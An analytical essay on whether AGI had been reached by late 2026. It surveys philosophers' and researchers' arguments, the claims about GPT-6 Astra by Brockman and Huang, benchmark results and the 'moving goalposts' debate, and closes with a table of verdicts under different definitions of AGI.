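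Agüera y Arcas still holds this view. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser in September 2026. He argues that a model that learns to predict the next word well can attempt almost anything a user can describe. People can reason without language, since some who lose it through brain damage can still play chess, but he says language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning.

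The comparison with ENIAC overrates the models. A universal computer can imitate any other, so even a slow one gets the right answer eventually. Nobody has shown anything similar for language models. On Daily Nous, Kenny Easwaran doubts that Turing would have applied his idea of universality to intelligence. A model from 2023 that couldn't complete a month-long project wouldn't have completed it even with a century. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were right about the models' breadth, but we can't infer from breadth how well the models did any task.

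### The claim in *Nature*

That February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made a stronger claim in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, which concerned the level of AI's abilities as well as their breadth. As Erika Johnson describes their argument in an article for their university, they require strong performance in several fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They compare AI with individual people. No individual knows everything or can do every task, so they don't expect a machine to either.

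They sort the evidence into three tiers:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make.

They conclude that the leading models had reached the first two tiers, which is as much as we ask of people. The evidence of expertise has since become much stronger, above all in mathematics.

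Chen and colleagues also say that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. This is true, but we have good reason to, because mental abilities tend to go together in people. A student who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly remember next week what she learned today. A machine might win the medal and remember nothing, so the medal is weaker evidence about its other abilities. Tim Maudlin makes a related point with apples. We can usually recognise one in a shop at a glance, but we should look harder if we know that many people have been making imitations.

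### Four objections and the replies

Philosophers disagreed about the article's conclusion. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (Leiter Reports, 2026), Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote that it had been true for more than two years, while others thought it absurd. Much of the dispute was about four objections Chen and colleagues had tried to answer.

**Agency.** Chen and colleagues argue that an oracle that only answers questions would still be intelligent. A commenter on Leiter Reports replies that nobody specifies the task in a new and open-ended situation, so a general intelligence must work out what is worth doing. On this view, if the user has to decide that, the general intelligence is the user's. Another commenter points out that companies have commercial reasons to avoid models with unpredictable goals, and that researchers have already studied agents that set their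 own. So the lack of self-chosen goals probably isn't a permanent limit of the technology. But choosing good goals is harder than just choosing goals, and models have been worse than human researchers at picking out promising research proposals.

Chen and colleagues say that requiring an intelligent being to have a body is an anthropocentric bias. They argue that nobody would deny the intelligence of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, or of an imaginary alien who talks to us by radio. Will Conner replies that Hawking did have a body, and that the real requirement is a mind that adapts to feedback from its surroundings. Today's agents partly meet that requirement, for example when they run a program, read the error message and correct the code.

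Daniel Story's objection is more serious. Chen and colleagues start with a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Controlling a body seems to be one of these tasks, so they define AGI by human abilities and then reject one of those abilities as a biased standard. Story says the alien might be intelligent but wouldn't have AGI in this sense.

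Chen and colleagues could reply that the definition was only a starting point, which they refine by comparing cases such as Einstein, aliens and oracles. But they would have to explain which human abilities still count, because otherwise the definition could too easily leave out whatever machines do badly.

**Slow learning.** Chen and colleagues say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. Elisa Freschi objects that a child learns a language from a tiny fraction of the data that a model needs. The chess example answers her objection for skills a system already has, but not for its ability to learn new ones. The evidence for that ability has improved since February, because GPT-6 Astra learned ARC Prize's small games in fewer moves than most people needed. Its training still took vast amounts of data, but once trained, it could learn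 at least some new things quickly.

**False statements.** Chen and colleagues note that people also confidently state false memories. Freschi replies that models make different kinds of mistakes than people do, because they pick the wrong statistical association. A commenter on Daily Nous adds that a philosophy professor can say roughly which topics she knows less about, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable.

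*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, describes an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The models' verdicts often matched people's, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often withheld judgement while the models tended to answer confidently. The experiment dates from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

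### Benchmarks and mechanisms

Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also published a short reply in *Nature*, arguing that Chen and colleagues confuse success on benchmarks with general intelligence, which originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. A model trained on material that closely resembles a test may do badly on slightly different problems in the real world.

Some of their evidence is less convincing. They cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but slow adoption by companies could explain such a low figure. They also play down AI's success at open mathematical problems, partly because some of those problems had stayed open because they were obscure. That explanation doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge proved with Claude in November, after they had written their reply.

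Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects that we already know language models work by predicting text, so we don't need to suppose that they are intelligent to explain their behaviour. But explaining behaviour by its mechanism needn't rule out intelligence. A chess champion would still have played intelligently even if scientists could explain her moves by the firing of her neurons. And knowing that a model predicts text doesn't tell us much about how it solves a new problem. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the original article, says of these systems that "we do not understand why we were successful".

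The legal philosopher Brian Leiter cites a finding by law professors that models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Judges sometimes have political or practical reasons that they leave out of their written opinions, so a model trained on the opinions can't learn those reasons from them. A commenter asks whether this shows ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. It may, but a system that can't do a judge's work is below the human level at that work, whatever the cause.

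*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the article by Chen and colleagues, concludes that human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so AI has reached it in one sense but not in another. Chen and colleagues made a good case that models perform strongly in many fields, but they didn't show that models can do almost everything people can do.

### "AGI has arrived"

Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the best-known claims of September 2026. Both had used the word AGI earlier in the year. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Huang declared in March that AGI already existed. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he meant an AI agent that could create an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app's popularity soon faded. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company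 like Nvidia at zero. An app can become popular by luck, so one such success would be weak evidence of intelligence.

That spring, Brockman said he was "70 to 80% there". He expected AGI to be uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do with a computer. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that at the launch on 3 September, he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". Huang wrote three days after the launch that "AGI has arrived."

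AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) says that neither man defined AGI, but The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) says that Brockman used one of OpenAI's own definitions, "generally smarter than humans". That definition is too vague to help much. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asks which humans it refers to, what the AI is supposed to be smarter at, and what tools and memory it may use.

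Brockman's standard from the spring is easier to apply. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. But it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work with typed commands. These scores don't show that Astra could do almost any intellectual task on a computer, although they don't place it below the human level either, since people might not get full marks.

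Huang offered even less evidence and had an obvious financial interest. The Next Web notes that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI and sold the chips that trained Astra. Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built the data centre and had its own interest in calling the site "the birthplace of AGI". Fortune (2026) reports that one cryptocurrency executive called Huang the "most credible referee", while Gary Marcus asked whether he had a financial incentive. The incentive doesn't make his claim false, but he gave readers no definition or evidence with which to check it.

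Others at OpenAI sounded more cautious. On the day of Huang's post, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. Sam Altman had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term".

### Astra and the proposed tests

The AGI Society, a research organisation, compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed. It found no generally accepted test for AGI. Some tests, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, need a robot, and others have never had an agreed procedure. The society had evidence only from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace test, which a machine passes by creating something that its designers can't explain.

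A few days after the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of liquids and gases always have smooth solutions. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. The AGI Society rightly says that the proof doesn't show what Astra itself could do.

The same rule applies less strictly to earlier models. If GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute conversation test, Astra probably could too, since a stronger successor usually keeps its predecessor's abilities. But a stronger model's success doesn't show that a weaker one would pass. The rule matters especially for AGI, because generality means one system can do many things.

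### Those who say not yet

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was more generous to the model than to Huang, calling it impressive and a genuine advance. He was pleased that it wrote down compact rules for each of ARC Prize's games and reasoned with them, because he had argued for years that AI needed to do this. But he said that nobody yet knew how robust this ability was, and he expected many failures at open-ended real-world tasks.

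Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra didn't fail at something trivial that an eight-year-old can do. A commenter on Leiter Reports gives an example from earlier models. When the statistician Gary Smith asked them to draw a possum and label its body parts, they drew a good possum, but the label "ear" might point to a foot. Developers may well have fixed this since. Any such failure refutes the claim Walsh was answering, that AI can do everything people can, but not Chen and colleagues, who never said that models had no weaknesses.

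Two pioneers of AGI research also told Musser that they were unconvinced. Joscha Bach says that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet, and he imagines one that has read far less than we have but reasons much better. No person meets that standard, so failing it can't show that a system is below the human level. Ben Goertzel says that Astra lacks a creative spark and only does faster what he could do himself. The second point is a good argument that Astra isn't superhuman, but a machine that could do everything Goertzel can would be remarkably close to human-level AI, so his complaint about creativity is more important.

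Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in October that AGI was two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide. He had earlier listed memory, consistency and continuous learning among the unsolved problems. Brockman told Stratechery that it doesn't matter whether a system remembers by changing its internal settings or by writing notes, as long as it learns and adapts. He is right that we should judge memory by what it lets a system do, but it is still unclear whether notes can replace months of experience in a job.

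Hassabis also has a very demanding definition, which explains part of his disagreement with Brockman, but not why Shane Legg disagrees with Brockman too. In November, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026), Legg provisionally gave a 65% chance that minimal AGI would arrive before 2028. Minimal AGI only has to match most people, which is fairly close to Brockman's standard from the spring. So Legg and Brockman seem to disagree partly about what current systems can do, which better tests could help settle.

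### Moving the goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of raising the standard whenever a machine meets it. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), a reader's notes on the *Nature* article, quotes Chen and colleagues' complaint about hypotheses that "retreat before each new success". Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes a similar argument by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who says that when machines acquire an ability that seemed uniquely human, people dismiss it as merely mechanical.

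It is fair to change a test because a machine passed it without the ability the test was meant to measure, but not merely because a machine passed.

By this standard, people were right to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence. Chess had seemed a good test because people need a range of mental abilities to play it well, but Deep Blue beat the world champion and could do nothing else. The five-minute imitation game has a similar weakness, since GPT-4.5 did best when it hid much of what it knew. That is a reason to use longer conversations with better interrogators, but not to stop using conversation as a test.

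ARC-AGI-3 is a harder case. In the spring of 2026, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that even the top models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* presented its dataset as proof that "we do not yet have AGI." By September, Astra had nearly a full score in one harness, but ARC Prize still didn't call it AGI.

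ARC Prize had said from the start that a full score wouldn't prove AGI, so this isn't a change of standard. The games are like an eye test for drivers, which can rule someone out but can't show that they can drive. Still, ARC Prize and anyone else who denies that Astra is AGI now need evidence other than these games. It would be unfair to conclude that the games never measured learning unless someone could show how a system might win them without learning the rules.

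Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses critics of pushing the definition of AGI towards superintelligence. Marcus helped develop the ten-ability definition, which compares AI with a well-educated adult, but he answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage, which include writing prize-winning books and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. The tasks date from 2024, so Marcus didn't invent them to exclude Astra. But hardly anybody could do them, so a system might fail them and still be at the human level.

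The standard for human-level AI has also become easier to meet. Huang's billion-dollar app was a much easier target than the definition in OpenAI's charter, and Quattrociocchi and his co-authors say that commercial interests have encouraged weaker definitions. One way to check a new test is to give it to ordinary adults. If they pass and the machine fails, the machine lacks an ability that ordinary people have. If they fail too, the test sets a standard above the ordinary human level.

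### Verdicts for December 2026

These verdicts apply to the strongest public models, run with the software people normally use with them. "Undetermined" means the evidence is missing or the definition is too vague to decide the case.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Generality alone | Reached | Models can attempt almost any task that a user can describe |
| Strong performance in many fields (Chen and colleagues) | Reached | Models do expert-level work in mathematics, programming and other fields |
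| Five-minute imitation game | Reached | GPT-4.5 had already passed in 2025 |
| Median person at most cognitive tasks | Undetermined | It depends on the list of tasks and on what share counts as "most" |
| Human level in all ten faculties or abilities | Undetermined | There is no full published profile, and people disagree about whether notes count as memory |
| Learning any skill as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | Undetermined | Astra did so in small games, but the definition covers every human skill |
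| Minimal AGI | Not reached, in Legg's view | Legg still describes it as a future event |
| All human cognitive abilities (Hassabis) | Not reached | Continuous learning and physical skills are still missing |
| OpenAI's charter, with physical work | Not reached | Machines can't yet do most physical jobs |
| OpenAI's charter, without physical work | Undetermined | Models often match experts at short tasks but have failed at most whole freelance projects |
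| Expert at non-physical work, including projects lasting months | Not reached | People still have to direct and correct long projects |
| Employment test | Not reached | Many jobs include essential tasks that machines can't do |
| Legg and Hutter's formula | Undetermined | Nobody can calculate the score of a model or a person |
| Transformative AI | Not reached | The economy hasn't changed on the scale of the Industrial Revolution |
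| Superintelligence | Not reached | AI surpasses the best people at some tasks, but not in nearly all fields |
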